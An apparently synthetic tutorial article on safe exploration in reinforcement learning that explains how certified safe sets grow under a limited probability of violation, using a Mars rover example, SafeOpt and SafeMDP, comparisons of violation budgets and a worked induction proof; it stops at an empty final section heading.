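# Growing a safe set of states in reinforcement learning under a limited probability of violation

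## The problem: learning by trial where some states must be avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or the controller of a machine, learns by trial. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour. Safe exploration is the part of the field that deals with settings where a bad trial does damage that later learning cannot repair. One family of methods starts the agent in a small set of states that its designers already know to be safe. The agent collects data there and moves into further states only when the data show that they are safe too. Throughout, the probability of a violation (a visit to a state that breaks the safety constraint) must not exceed a stated limit.

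### A rover on unknown ground

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simulated a rover on a height map of a real patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into squares one metre wide. The rover's current square is its *state*, written s. In each state it has four *actions*: drive one square up, down, left or right. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state, since a wheel may slip, though in this simulation every move ended on the intended square. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an *episode* is one run of a policy from a starting state for a fixed number of steps. After each step the agent, here the rover, receives a number called the *reward*, which might be 1 when the rover is beside a rock worth sampling and 0 otherwise. The usual goal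 is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include everything that matters for the future. A slow rover's state may need only its position, but a car's must also include its speed.

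A state s is safe when g(s) ≥ h, where g is a function unknown at the start and h is a threshold. For the rover, g is the drop in height from one square to the next, so a climb gives a negative number. The rover can climb a slope of at most 30°, and Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25° to leave a margin, which makes h equal to −tan 25° times one metre, or about −0.47 m. A step up of half a metre therefore counts as a violation, although the rover could climb about 58 cm. Because this g depends on a move rather than a square, they insert an extra state for every move, which makes g a function of states again. The rover knows what its controls do but has to learn the heights.

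### Learning of a danger by meeting it

An ordinary learner improves its estimate of an action by taking the action. If the far side of a crater's rim is a trap, the learner finds this out by driving over the rim.

In a common method, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one. Suppose the rover picks at random in one step out of ten, and one of the four moves from some square leads into a crater it cannot leave. Each visit to that square then has a 2.5% chance of ending the mission, and over forty visits the chance exceeds 60%. More sophisticated methods can be worse. The exploration algorithm R-MAX adds a bonus to every transition the agent does not yet know well, including those inside an unvisited crater, which encourages the rover to enter it.

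Many exploration algorithms are proven to explore efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, showed why these proofs are of little use for physical machines. Almost all of them assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from any mistake, but a helicopter can't recover from a crash. When they ran a standard exploration algorithm on a simulated stretch of Mars, it quickly got stuck in a crater, and a cautious one covered more ground.

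Much work on constrained reinforcement learning in effect lets the agent learn first and obey the constraint afterwards. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the task is to find the most rewarding policy among those whose expected total cost per episode, J(π), is at most a cost budget d. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many algorithms for this problem meet the budget only once they have converged, and may exceed it before then. They set a stricter requirement that J(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n, starting with the first, where πₙ is the policy the agent runs in episode n.

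The difference between limiting expected cost and avoiding violations is large in practice. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, measured violation rates over the last tenth of training on simulated robot tasks. On one navigation task, PointGoal, the rates of five established methods that limit expected cost were still between 17% and 62%. A limit on expected cost permits some violations, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the methods exceeded their limits. But they are too high for training a real robot near people.

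None of this matters much if the agent learns in a simulator, where it can restart after a crash. A simulator is the right choice for a game or for a machine that engineers understand well. But to simulate the rover's terrain, engineers would need to know the heights that the rover is there to discover. Vignola and colleagues argue that the danger of learning on the real system largely confines reinforcement learning to problems that people can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations.

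### Safe now, and able to be kept safe

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall 30 metres away, and full braking slows it by 5 metres per second each second. The constraint is that the distance to the wall stays at or above zero, so g is the distance and h is 0. The car is in a safe state because g is 30, but it will hit the wall because stopping takes 40 metres. Even with full braking, it reaches the wall at 10 metres per second.

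A safe state, in this narrow sense, meets the constraint while the agent is in it, but the agent may still violate the constraint a second later. Hao and colleagues use a braking car of this kind as a test case, with distance and speed as the state. They distinguish the set of states that meet the constraint now from the set of states from which a particular policy keeps meeting it at every later step with probability one. The second set depends on the policy. For example, a driver who never uses more than half the braking force needs 80 metres to stop, while one who brakes fully needs 40. Full braking gives the largest set any policy can have. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation that also has a braking example, uses the names "constraint set" for the states that are acceptable now and "maximal safe set" for those that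 the best control can keep acceptable.

The rover in the crater has a different problem. Driving downhill breaks no rule about climbing, and the rover can stay safe indefinitely by driving on the level crater floor. But it cannot get out, so it learns nothing more about the rest of the map. Methods for such agents therefore also require a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to the caution of a skier who does not go down into a valley that has no lift.

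### What the agent needs before its first step

If the value of g on one square had no bearing on its value on neighbouring squares, data about visited squares would tell the agent nothing about unvisited ones, and any new square could be unsafe. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) call the task "hopeless" without assumptions, meaning that the agent would not know where to begin.

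So the designers have to supply a *safe seed*, an initial set of states that they know to be safe. For the rover, this is some level ground around the landing spot. Turchetta and colleagues also require that the rover can drive between any two seed states without leaving the seed. A single square meets this requirement if the rover has an action that keeps it there. Sui and colleagues studied how to choose electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where exploration starts from therapies close to ones that doctors already know to be safe. When the agent does not know how its own actions move it, the seed can be a policy. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below d, with some margin, under every model of the motion that is consistent with prior knowledge.

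The designers must also supply an assumption that carries knowledge from visited states to unvisited ones. The simplest is a limit on how fast g can change:

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L · dist(s, s′) for all states s and s′.

Here dist is the distance between two states and L is the *Lipschitz constant*. If L is 0.1 per metre, g can fall by at most 0.5 within five metres of a measurement. A second form of the smoothness assumption uses a *kernel*, a function that describes how closely the values of g at two points are related. The kernel defines a norm, which measures how irregular a function is, and the norm of g is assumed to stay below a known bound B. Vignola and colleagues apply the same idea to the dynamics. They start from a prior model of the motion, such as a simulator, and assume that the true dynamics differ from it by a function of bounded norm. The designers then have a class of models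 that contains the true one, and they can ask whether a policy is safe under all of them.

Everything that follows depends on L and B, which are hard to choose. If either is too high, the agent hardly leaves its seed, and if either is too low, it will certify unsafe states. Data from safe states cannot fully determine L and B, because the heights measured so far may show no sign of a sheer drop two squares ahead.

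### From noisy readings to an interval

Turchetta and colleagues assumed that the error in each of the rover's height readings has a standard deviation of 7.5 cm. If the rover averages nine independent readings of one square, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, and the range within 5 cm of the average will contain the true height in about 95% of repetitions. This range is a *confidence interval*, which is a range computed from noisy data by a method that captures the true value with at least a stated probability.

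If each square's interval has a 95% chance of being right, we should expect about 420 of the map's 8,400 intervals to be wrong. One wrong interval can be enough to put the rover in a state it must avoid. The methods therefore need all the intervals, for all states and all rounds of measurement, to be right at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ. The number δ is the *certificate error*, the probability (over the noise in the data) that at least one certificate is wrong.

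Averaging repeated readings gives an interval only for the square where the rover took them. To get one for a square it has never visited, most of these methods use a *Gaussian process*, which can be pictured as a very large pile of random height maps, all about as smooth as real ground. Before any measurement, the maps differ everywhere. Once the rover has measured a few heights, maps that fit the readings badly count for less. The maps that still count are nearly the same close to a measured square but differ widely far from it. A short formula gives their average, μ(s), and their spread, σ(s), at each square s without generating any maps. The kernel specifies how smooth the maps are. For the Martian terrain, Turchetta and colleagues chose one under which heights vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres and remain similar over distances of roughly 14.5 metres.

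The interval for g(s) is then μ(s) plus or minus √β times σ(s), and β decides how cautious the agent is. Both Sui and colleagues and Turchetta and colleagues prove that their intervals hold jointly with probability 1 − δ if, at the t-th measurement,

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where γ is the most information that t measurements could yield about g. The terrain need not really come out of a random pile of maps for this to hold. It is enough that the norm bound is true. But the formula is extremely cautious. At the tenth measurement with δ = 0.05, and with γ no larger than 1, the interval already extends more than 200 standard deviations to each side. In their 2016 simulations Turchetta and colleagues simply fixed β at 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. They said openly that this aims at safety in each round rather than over all rounds together, so the rover's good behaviour in those runs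 is evidence about the practical version and no test of the theorem.

### The common loop

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as the ability to return home with a probability that the user sets. In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced the growing safe set with SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only decisions it has certified from earlier measurements. SafeOpt was designed for decisions such as choosing a therapy, where the agent doesn't have to pass through other states to reach its choice. In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues combined the two ideas in SafeMDP, for an agent that has to travel to each measurement. The loop works as follows, with the rover as the agent.

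1. The rover computes an interval for every state. It certifies a state when, even at the worst values that the intervals allow, the smoothness assumption puts g at or above h there. SafeMDP also demands a safe way to the state and a safe way back. The states that pass form the *certified safe set*.
2. Among the certified states, the rover looks for those where a favourable reading could certify something new. It picks the one with the widest interval, where a single reading has the most to add.
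3. It drives there by the shortest route inside the certified set and takes a reading.
4. It updates the Gaussian process, recomputes the intervals and adds whatever states now pass.

One round of this is an *expansion step*, though many rounds add nothing to the certified set. Sui and colleagues describe the set as staying the same for several rounds until there is enough evidence for it to grow. It never shrinks, because the agent intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones for the same state, so the bounds never loosen. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still uses this technique. The loop ends when no candidates are left, or when the widest interval among the candidates is narrower than an accuracy the user has chosen.

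Newer methods change the steps more than their order. The agent of Vignola and colleagues certifies whole policies. It simulates each policy under many sampled models of the motion and certifies it only if it satisfies the constraint in all of them. The agent then runs the most rewarding certified policy, and seeks extra information only when that policy would gather too little.

Even a perfect run of the loop can leave safe ground unexplored. A plateau across a ravine may be level and harmless, but if every route to it crosses unsafe squares, no algorithm under the same rules can get the rover there. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best decision an algorithm can reach from the seed, which may be much worse than the best decision overall.

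## What the violation budget limits

For the rover with its height map, the limit on violations is the certificate error δ. Other papers on safe reinforcement learning state similar-looking limits, often also written as δ. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) uses δ for the accepted probability that an episode contains a violation. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the average total cost allowed per episode, which can be as high as 50 in the paper's tasks. Both are *violation budgets*, but a policy can stay within one kind and far exceed another.

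Five kinds of violation budget are common. To compare them, suppose that an episode passes through states s₁, …, s_T, and let N be the number of violations in the episode, meaning states with g(s) < h.

### Wrong maps and slipping wheels

Let Sₙ be the certified safe set after n expansion steps. A limit on the certificate error has the form

P(for some n, Sₙ contains a state s with g(s) < h) ≤ δ.

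Suppose engineers send 100 identical rovers to the same kind of ground, each with its own sensor noise and with δ set to 0.05. They should expect at most five of the rovers ever to certify an unsafe square. The others can drive inside their certified sets for years without a violation, as long as every move ends where it should. But a rover that has certified an unsafe square may drive over it every day, because δ does not limit what happens after a mistake.

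A failure tolerance limits the chance of a violation in an episode in which the agent follows policy π:

P(N ≥ 1 | π) ≤ α.

Here the randomness comes from the motion, such as a wheel slipping, and from any random choices the policy makes. It is drawn anew in each episode, so if α is 0.05, each of the 100 rovers may have a violation in one episode out of twenty, even with a perfect map. Chen and colleagues use this definition of safety. Control theorists call it a joint or mission-wide chance constraint, the terms used in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026).

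The two kinds of chance are easy to confuse. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compared seven ways to write a safety constraint and placed SafeOpt and SafeMDP under one that must hold with probability one at every step. The theorems about both algorithms hold only with probability 1 − δ, but this is consistent with the constraint because δ is the chance that the certificates are wrong. If the certificates are right and every move ends where the agent intended, no violation can occur.

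A method that learns from data about an agent with uncertain motion needs both numbers. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) describes a test that uses them together. The learner runs a candidate policy for fresh episodes and computes an upper confidence bound on its probability of violation. It accepts the policy if the bound is at most the allowed probability, α, and otherwise reports the case as unresolved. Suppose α is 1% and δ is 5%. Accepting a policy then takes 299 episodes even if no violation occurs, because a policy with a 1% chance of violation per episode has just under a 5% chance of completing that many without one. On a real machine, these test episodes are dangerous too, because the learner has not yet accepted the policy it is running.

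A failure tolerance counts a failed episode once, however many violations it contains, so minimising cost can favour failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) tests controllers that minimise an operating cost while keeping the probability of failure below a limit. In the simplest test environment, the standard controller's average cost was 16.38 in safe runs and 0.96 in unsafe ones. Minimising the overall average therefore favoured failing as often as the limit allowed. An alternative controller, which optimised only the performance of the safe runs, had an average cost of 6.85 in unsafe runs and almost the same average cost as the standard controller in safe ones.

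### A small chance at every step

Some methods limit the chance of a violation at each step separately:

P(g(s_t) < h) ≤ ε for every t from 1 to T.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of a violation (ε = 1%), the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 1,000 steps it is more than 99.99%. To keep the chance at 1% for a whole 100-step episode, a designer can allow each step only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation.

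Steps are seldom independent, though. A rover that has slid onto steep ground will probably still be there one step later. Suppose that episodes last 100 steps, and that one episode in 100 consists entirely of violations while the others have none. Each step then has a 1% chance of a violation, and 1% of episodes contain one. If every episode instead has exactly one violation, at a random step, each step still has a 1% chance, but all episodes contain a violation. A limit of 1% per step therefore allows the share of episodes with a violation to be as high as 100%.

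Even without independence, Boole's inequality guarantees that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities, so P(N ≥ 1) ≤ Tε. Control theorists have long used it to replace a limit on a whole mission with limits on its steps, which requires deciding how to divide the budget among them.

### Expected cost

Most of the field works with an average. Researchers call a Markov decision process with a cost budget d a *constrained Markov decision process*, and usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book for the idea. If c(s, a) is the cost of a step, which is never negative, the limit is

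J(π) = E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d.

If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, J(π) is the expected number of violations, E[N]. A budget of d = 1 therefore permits one violation in every episode, or 100 violations in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Chen and colleagues object that an expected-cost limit can accept violations in every episode if there are few enough of them, which makes it a poor fit for a car that must never hit a pedestrian.

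A limit d on average cost is popular because it is mathematically convenient. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so an algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and then learn in the usual way. It raises the weight λ when the average cost is above d and lowers it when the average is below. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that two policies with the same average cost lead to the same correction, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other has rare disasters.

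They measured how much this matters on simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They tested each trained policy on 100 episodes and computed its average cost over all of them and over the worst ten. One task was a version of PointGoal, the navigation task on which Hao and colleagues found high violation rates. On that task, constrained policy optimization had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. It also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for three of the other algorithms. The other four algorithms exceeded the budget even on average, with costs between 47 and 55. Each algorithm had only three or four training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but no algorithm kept the average of its worst ten episodes within the budget on any of the navigation tasks.

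Limiting the average cost can be the wrong choice even when the total cost is what matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. A car that uses less than a full battery on average will still be stranded on days when it needs more. Designers can instead limit the probability that the total cost of an episode exceeds a threshold. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies stricter constraints, which must hold with probability one, even during training.

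### From an average to a probability

An expected-cost budget does limit the chance of a violation if it is small enough. The argument is a case of *Markov's inequality*. Let I be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. When there is no violation, I and N are both 0, and when there is at least one, I is 1 and N is 1 or more. So I is never larger than N, and neither is its average:

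P(N ≥ 1) = E[I] ≤ E[N] ≤ d.

A budget of d = 0.01 expected violations per episode therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. The bound is useless for a budget of 25, since no probability exceeds 1. By the same reasoning, the chance that an episode's total cost reaches a is at most d/a. With d = 25, up to a quarter of episodes could each have a total cost of 100.

Limiting the probability of a failed episode, P(N ≥ 1), to α does not limit the expected number of violations, E[N], to α. A policy that commits 100 violations in one episode out of a hundred, and none in the others, has a failure probability of 1%, but its expected number of violations is 1. The limit on failure probability implies only that E[N] ≤ αT, because an episode of T steps has at most T violations. The three limits are equivalent only when set to zero. If an episode has no chance of a violation, then none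 of its steps does either, and the expected count is zero.

Chen and colleagues used these relations to compare the rewards that the two kinds of limit allow. Any policy with E[N] ≤ α is also safe with probability 1 − α, a result they credit to Paternain and colleagues (2022). A designer who wants a failure tolerance of α can therefore use an ordinary expected-cost algorithm with the budget set to α. However, this budget excludes some acceptable policies. For example, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes and then spends 50 steps in unsafe states meets a failure tolerance of 1%, but its expected count of 0.5 is fifty times the corresponding budget of 0.01.

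Let R_count be the best expected reward under the limit E[N] ≤ α, and R_prob the best under P(N ≥ 1) ≤ α. Chen and colleagues proved that

R_count ≤ R_prob ≤ R_count + λα(T − 1)/T.

The left side holds because every policy that meets the count limit also meets the probability limit. On the right, λ is the rate at which the best reward would rise if the designers accepted a larger share of unsafe states, so the gap is small when safety requires giving up little reward. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any policy. Because λ depends on α, a strict limit does not always mean a small gap. In one of the paper's navigation tests, which used a simpler form of policy, the bound on the gap did not clearly tend to shrink as the safety level rose.

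The 2023 experiments also included policies trained directly on the failure probability. One task was to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its speed below a limit at every step, with a target of 95% safe episodes. A policy trained only for reward kept to the speed limit in 84.3% of episodes, and one trained with an expected-cost constraint did so in 89.0%. Two versions of the direct method reached 93.3% and 95.3%. These figures compare training procedures and do not test the theorem. The expected-cost policy cannot have met the count limit E[N] ≤ 0.05, because that would have guaranteed at least 95% safe episodes. On a simulated car task, the direct method was safe 99% of the time, compared with 89% for an expected-cost method, and earned nearly twice the reward, though the expected-cost method's results varied widely between runs.

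In the simplest version of the direct method, an episode with even one violation contributes nothing to the estimate of how to make the policy safer, so learning is slow when most episodes fail. The better version gives credit for the steps before the violation, using an estimate of the chance that the rest of the episode will be safe. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) tried a compromise between counting single steps and judging whole episodes. They divide the episode into overlapping windows of consecutive states and limit the expected number of windows that contain a violation to α. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any violation is then at most α for any window length. This limits the expected number of violations when each window is one state, and the probability of failure when one window covers the whole episode.

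With windows of intermediate length, the condition can be stricter than at either extreme. If windows are ten states long, a single violation in the middle of an episode counts ten times, once for each window that contains it. Chen and Paternain nevertheless report that intermediate windows balance reward and safety better than either extreme on six simulated tasks. Their algorithm does not enforce the stricter condition, because it sets the weight λ by the share of episodes without any violation. The windows only shape the signal from which the policy learns.

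Discounting further weakens the link between average and probability. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ⁻¹, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at the last of 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a violation, and at the last of 1,000 steps as 0.00004. An agent could then break the constraint late in a long episode with almost no effect on the discounted total. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the resulting excess over α disappears as γ approaches 1, and gives a smaller allowance that restores the exact guarantee for any γ. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, this allowance is about 2,300 times smaller than the original and would probably stop the agent from doing anything useful.

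### Counting over all of training

The remaining kind of budget covers the whole learning process. Suppose training lasts K episodes and F of them contain a violation. The limit can be on the number or on the fraction:

F ≤ m, or F/K ≤ ρ.

Some methods account for such a number from the start. Engineers can read F off the training log, which they can't do with a probability, and F matters to an owner who has to pay for broken robots. A failure tolerance of 1% in each of 1,000 training episodes allows ten failed episodes on average, and if the episodes are independent, at least one failure is almost certain. A 1% limit on the fraction of failed episodes does not limit the probability of failure in each episode, because all ten failures could come in the first ten episodes, while the agent is running policies that always fail.

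Neither number measures how bad the failures are. The experiments of Kwon and colleagues illustrate this, though they count an episode as a failure only if its total cost C exceeds the budget d, rather than for any single violation. Their agents learn a new task without changing the weights of their neural network, which chooses actions based on the history of earlier episodes it receives as input. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot incurs a cost when it runs faster than a limit it does not know. It has ten episodes to learn, and the measurements cover all ten, including the early ones when it is still searching for the limit.

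Kwon and colleagues compared two methods. Safe AD trains the network to imitate the recorded histories of a teacher. Their own method, A-Lag, uses the same kind of network but adds a penalty on actions with a high predicted cost, and increases the penalty after an episode that went over budget. In Ant, Safe AD exceeded the budget in 35.6% of episodes and A-Lag in 18.4%. But the average excess, counting episodes within budget as zero, was 2.17 for Safe AD and 2.23 for A-Lag. The two figures fit together because

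E[max(0, C − d)] = P(C > d) × E[C − d | C > d].

In episodes that went over budget, A-Lag exceeded it by about 12 on average and Safe AD by about 6. The penalty contributed to the size of the excess. With the penalty switched off, the same A-Lag network went over budget slightly more often, in 21.0% of episodes, but its average excess was 1.56.

In HalfCheetah, a similar task with a two-legged robot, the order was reversed. A-Lag had the lower average cost and the lower average excess, but it went over budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3% for Safe AD. These are averages over three training runs per method, so small differences between them mean little. The difference in Ant is large enough to affect which method to choose. There, A-Lag is better if any overrun ruins the robot, and the two are about equal if the damage grows in proportion to the excess. If only large overruns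 do harm, Safe AD may well be safer.

| Violation budget | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate error δ | At least one wrong certificate in up to a fraction δ of complete learning runs | How many violations follow from a wrong certificate, and failures caused by chance in the motion |
| Failure tolerance α | A violation in up to a fraction α of episodes | How many violations a failed episode contains, how severe they are, and how many episodes fail over all of training |
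| Chance ε at each step | An unsafe state at any given step with probability up to ε | Whether violations fall in the same few episodes or are spread over many; the chance per episode can be as high as Tε |
| Expected cost d | Any pattern of costs with an average of at most d, including a violation in every episode if d is 1 or more | How the cost is spread over episodes, and how bad the worst ones are |
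| Number m or fraction ρ over training | Up to m failed episodes, or ρK out of K, at any time | When the failures come, how severe they are, and how safe the final policy is |

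## How one measurement certifies unvisited states

An agent that can measure any certified state directly, as a doctor can when choosing the next stimulation setting, needs only one of these budgets, the certificate error δ. This case is simpler than the rover's, but it is enough to show why measuring one state can prove that another is safe.

### The interval at each state

Before the first reading, the Gaussian process gives each state s a mean of 0 and a variance of k(s, s), where k is the kernel. Suppose the agent then measures the states x₁, …, x_t and obtains the readings y₁, …, y_t. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the standard formulas for the new mean and variance:

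μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(s)

Here y is the list of readings, k(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured state, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance that the model assigns to the noise. With a single reading y at a state x, the formulas reduce to

μ(s) = k(s, x) y / (k(x, x) + λ) and σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, x)² / (k(x, x) + λ).

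Suppose that k(s, s) is 1 everywhere, λ is 0.01 and the reading is 1.3. At x, the mean becomes 1.29 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.10. At a neighbour with k(s, x) = 0.9, the mean is 1.16 and the deviation is 0.44. At a distant state with k(s, x) = 0.1, the mean is 0.13 and the deviation is 0.995, so the reading has changed almost nothing there. The formula for σ² does not include the readings y, so the agent can calculate how much a measurement would narrow each interval before taking it.

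The interval for g(s) is μ(s) ± βσ(s). Most newer papers also write the multiplier of σ(s) as β, but Sui and colleagues write it as √β.

How large β must be depends on what the designers assume about g. If g really is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and D is a finite set of states, Srinivas and colleagues show that it is enough to take

β² = 2 log(π² |D| t² / 6δ).

A normally distributed quantity differs from its mean by more than β standard deviations with probability at most e^(−β²/2). β is set at each round so that these probabilities, added over all states and all rounds, total at most δ. For the 8,400 squares of the rover's map and δ = 0.05, β is about 5.9 at the tenth measurement.

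The alternative is to treat g as fixed and rely on the norm bound B, as the very cautious formula behind SafeOpt's guarantee does. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that a much smaller multiplier is enough:

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R measures the size of the noise (for normally distributed errors, their standard deviation), and γ is again the most information that the measurements could yield about g. With this β and λ slightly above 1, the intervals hold simultaneously for all states and all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. If B and R are 1, γ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the multiplier is about 4.5, whereas the older formula gives about 299 at the tenth measurement.

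β grows as data come in because γ does. On a two-dimensional map, γ grows no faster than (log t)³ for the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. For rougher functions, the bound grows like a power of t, so the intervals must be wider. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) derives a newer bound of this type, which depends on a running upper bound on the noise variance.

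Srinivas and colleagues point out that, on a continuous domain, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability one, so a result proved under one of the two assumptions about g does not apply under the other. On a finite set of states, the norm is always finite for many common kernels, but the designers still have to supply a value for B.

### Carrying the bound to a neighbour

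Let ℓ(s) be the lower end of the interval at s and u(s) the upper end. The agent certifies a state s if there is an already certified state s′ with

ℓ(s′) − L · dist(s′, s) ≥ h.

The left side is the lowest value that g could have at s, given that g is at least ℓ(s′) at s′ and falls by at most L per unit of distance. The lower bound at s′ therefore certifies every state within a distance of (ℓ(s′) − h)/L from s′.

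Suppose five cells, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row one unit apart, with h = 0 and L = 0.5. The true values of g are 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, so all five cells are safe. The agent initially knows this only about cell 0, its seed. Readings there give a lower bound of 1.2 on g. The radius is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, which covers cells 1 and 2, where g is at least 0.7 and 0.2 respectively. At cell 3, g could be as low as −0.3, so the agent does not certify it yet.

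Next, the agent measures cell 2 and obtains a lower bound of 0.7. This certifies cell 3, where g is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Cell 4 is safe, but the agent cannot certify it by this rule, no matter how many measurements it takes in the other cells. Even if the agent knew g exactly at cell 3, it could conclude only that g is at least 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 at cell 4. Exact knowledge of g at cell 2 gives the same bound, 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and cells 0 and 1 give even lower bounds.

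A more careful choice of L would not help. Any smaller constant would be wrong, because g falls by exactly 0.5 between cells 2 and 3. The true drop from cell 3 to cell 4 is only 0.1, but a single L has to cover the whole row, so the agent must allow for a drop of 0.5 between any two neighboring cells.

### SafeOpt line by line

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt for problems in which g is also the quantity to maximise. For example, a doctor wants the strongest muscle response to stimulation, and that response has to stay above a threshold. The algorithm runs as follows, where S₀ is the seed.

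1. Set the starting interval C₀(s) to [h, ∞) for every state in the seed, and to the whole number line for every other state.
2. In round t, intersect the previous interval with the newest one: C_t(s) = C_{t−1}(s) ∩ [μ(s) ± βσ(s)]. Call its ends ℓ_t(s) and u_t(s), and its width w_t(s).
3. Let S_t be the set of all s for which some s′ in S_{t−1} satisfies ℓ_t(s′) − L · dist(s′, s) ≥ h.
4. Let G_t be the set of all s′ in S_t for which some s outside S_t satisfies u_t(s′) − L · dist(s′, s) ≥ h.
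5. Let M_t be the set of all s in S_t whose upper bound u_t(s) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in S_t.
6. Measure the state in G_t or M_t with the widest interval, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

S_t is called the *pessimistic set* because step 3 uses the worst values the data allow. Using the best values instead gives the *optimistic set*, which consists of S_t and all the states that the upper bounds in S_t could certify. The members of G_t are the *expanders*, the certified states where a favourable measurement could add a new state to S_t. When no expanders are left, the pessimistic and optimistic sets are the same. M_t contains the states that could still have the highest value of g.

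The table shows a possible run on the five cells, with invented intervals.

| Cell | True value of g | After readings of cell 0 | After readings of cell 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.22 to 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.02 to 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.4 | not certified | −0.2 to 1.1 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
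| 4 | 0.3 | not certified | not certified | not certified |

After the readings of cell 0, that cell is no longer an expander, because even if g were 1.4 there, it could still be −0.1 at cell 3. Cells 1 and 2 are expanders because their upper bounds are high, and SafeOpt measures cell 2, which has the widest interval. That interval still extends below zero, so the agent can measure cell 2 only because of what it learned at cell 0.

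The readings of cell 2 certify cell 3. Cell 4 could still be certified if g is at least 1.0 at cell 2 or 0.5 at cell 3, so SafeOpt keeps measuring both cells. It also measures cells 0 and 1 to find out which has the higher value. Once the upper bounds at cells 2 and 3 have fallen to 0.98 and 0.47, neither cell can certify cell 4, and the expansion ends. By then the lower bound at cell 0 is also above every other cell's upper bound, so the agent can identify cell 0 as the best certified cell.

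### Why no unsafe state gets in

If all the intervals hold, so that ℓ_t(s) ≤ g(s) for every state s in every round t, then every certified state is safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) proves this by induction over the rounds.

The states in S₀ are safe because the designers know them to be. Now suppose that all the states in S_{t−1} are safe, and take any state s in S_t. By step 3, there is a state s′ in S_{t−1} for which

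h ≤ ℓ_t(s′) − L · dist(s′, s) ≤ g(s′) − L · dist(s′, s) ≤ g(s).

The first inequality is the rule for certifying s. The second holds because the interval at s′ contains g(s′), and the third because L bounds how fast g can fall. So g(s) ≥ h, and s is safe.

All the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability that the agent ever certifies an unsafe state is at most δ. The rest of the argument is deterministic. The second inequality may not hold if B is too small, and the third may not hold if L is too small.

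The guarantee does not weaken as the agent moves away from its seed, because the chain of inequalities uses the interval at s′ but never the fact that s′ is safe. That fact matters only because the agent has to measure s′ to obtain a useful interval there. A state that the agent reaches after fifty certificates is therefore as well supported as the seed's nearest neighbour, and δ covers the whole chain. The guarantee does require every state in the seed to be safe, since the agent may measure an unsafe one in the first round.

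### Where the expansion stops

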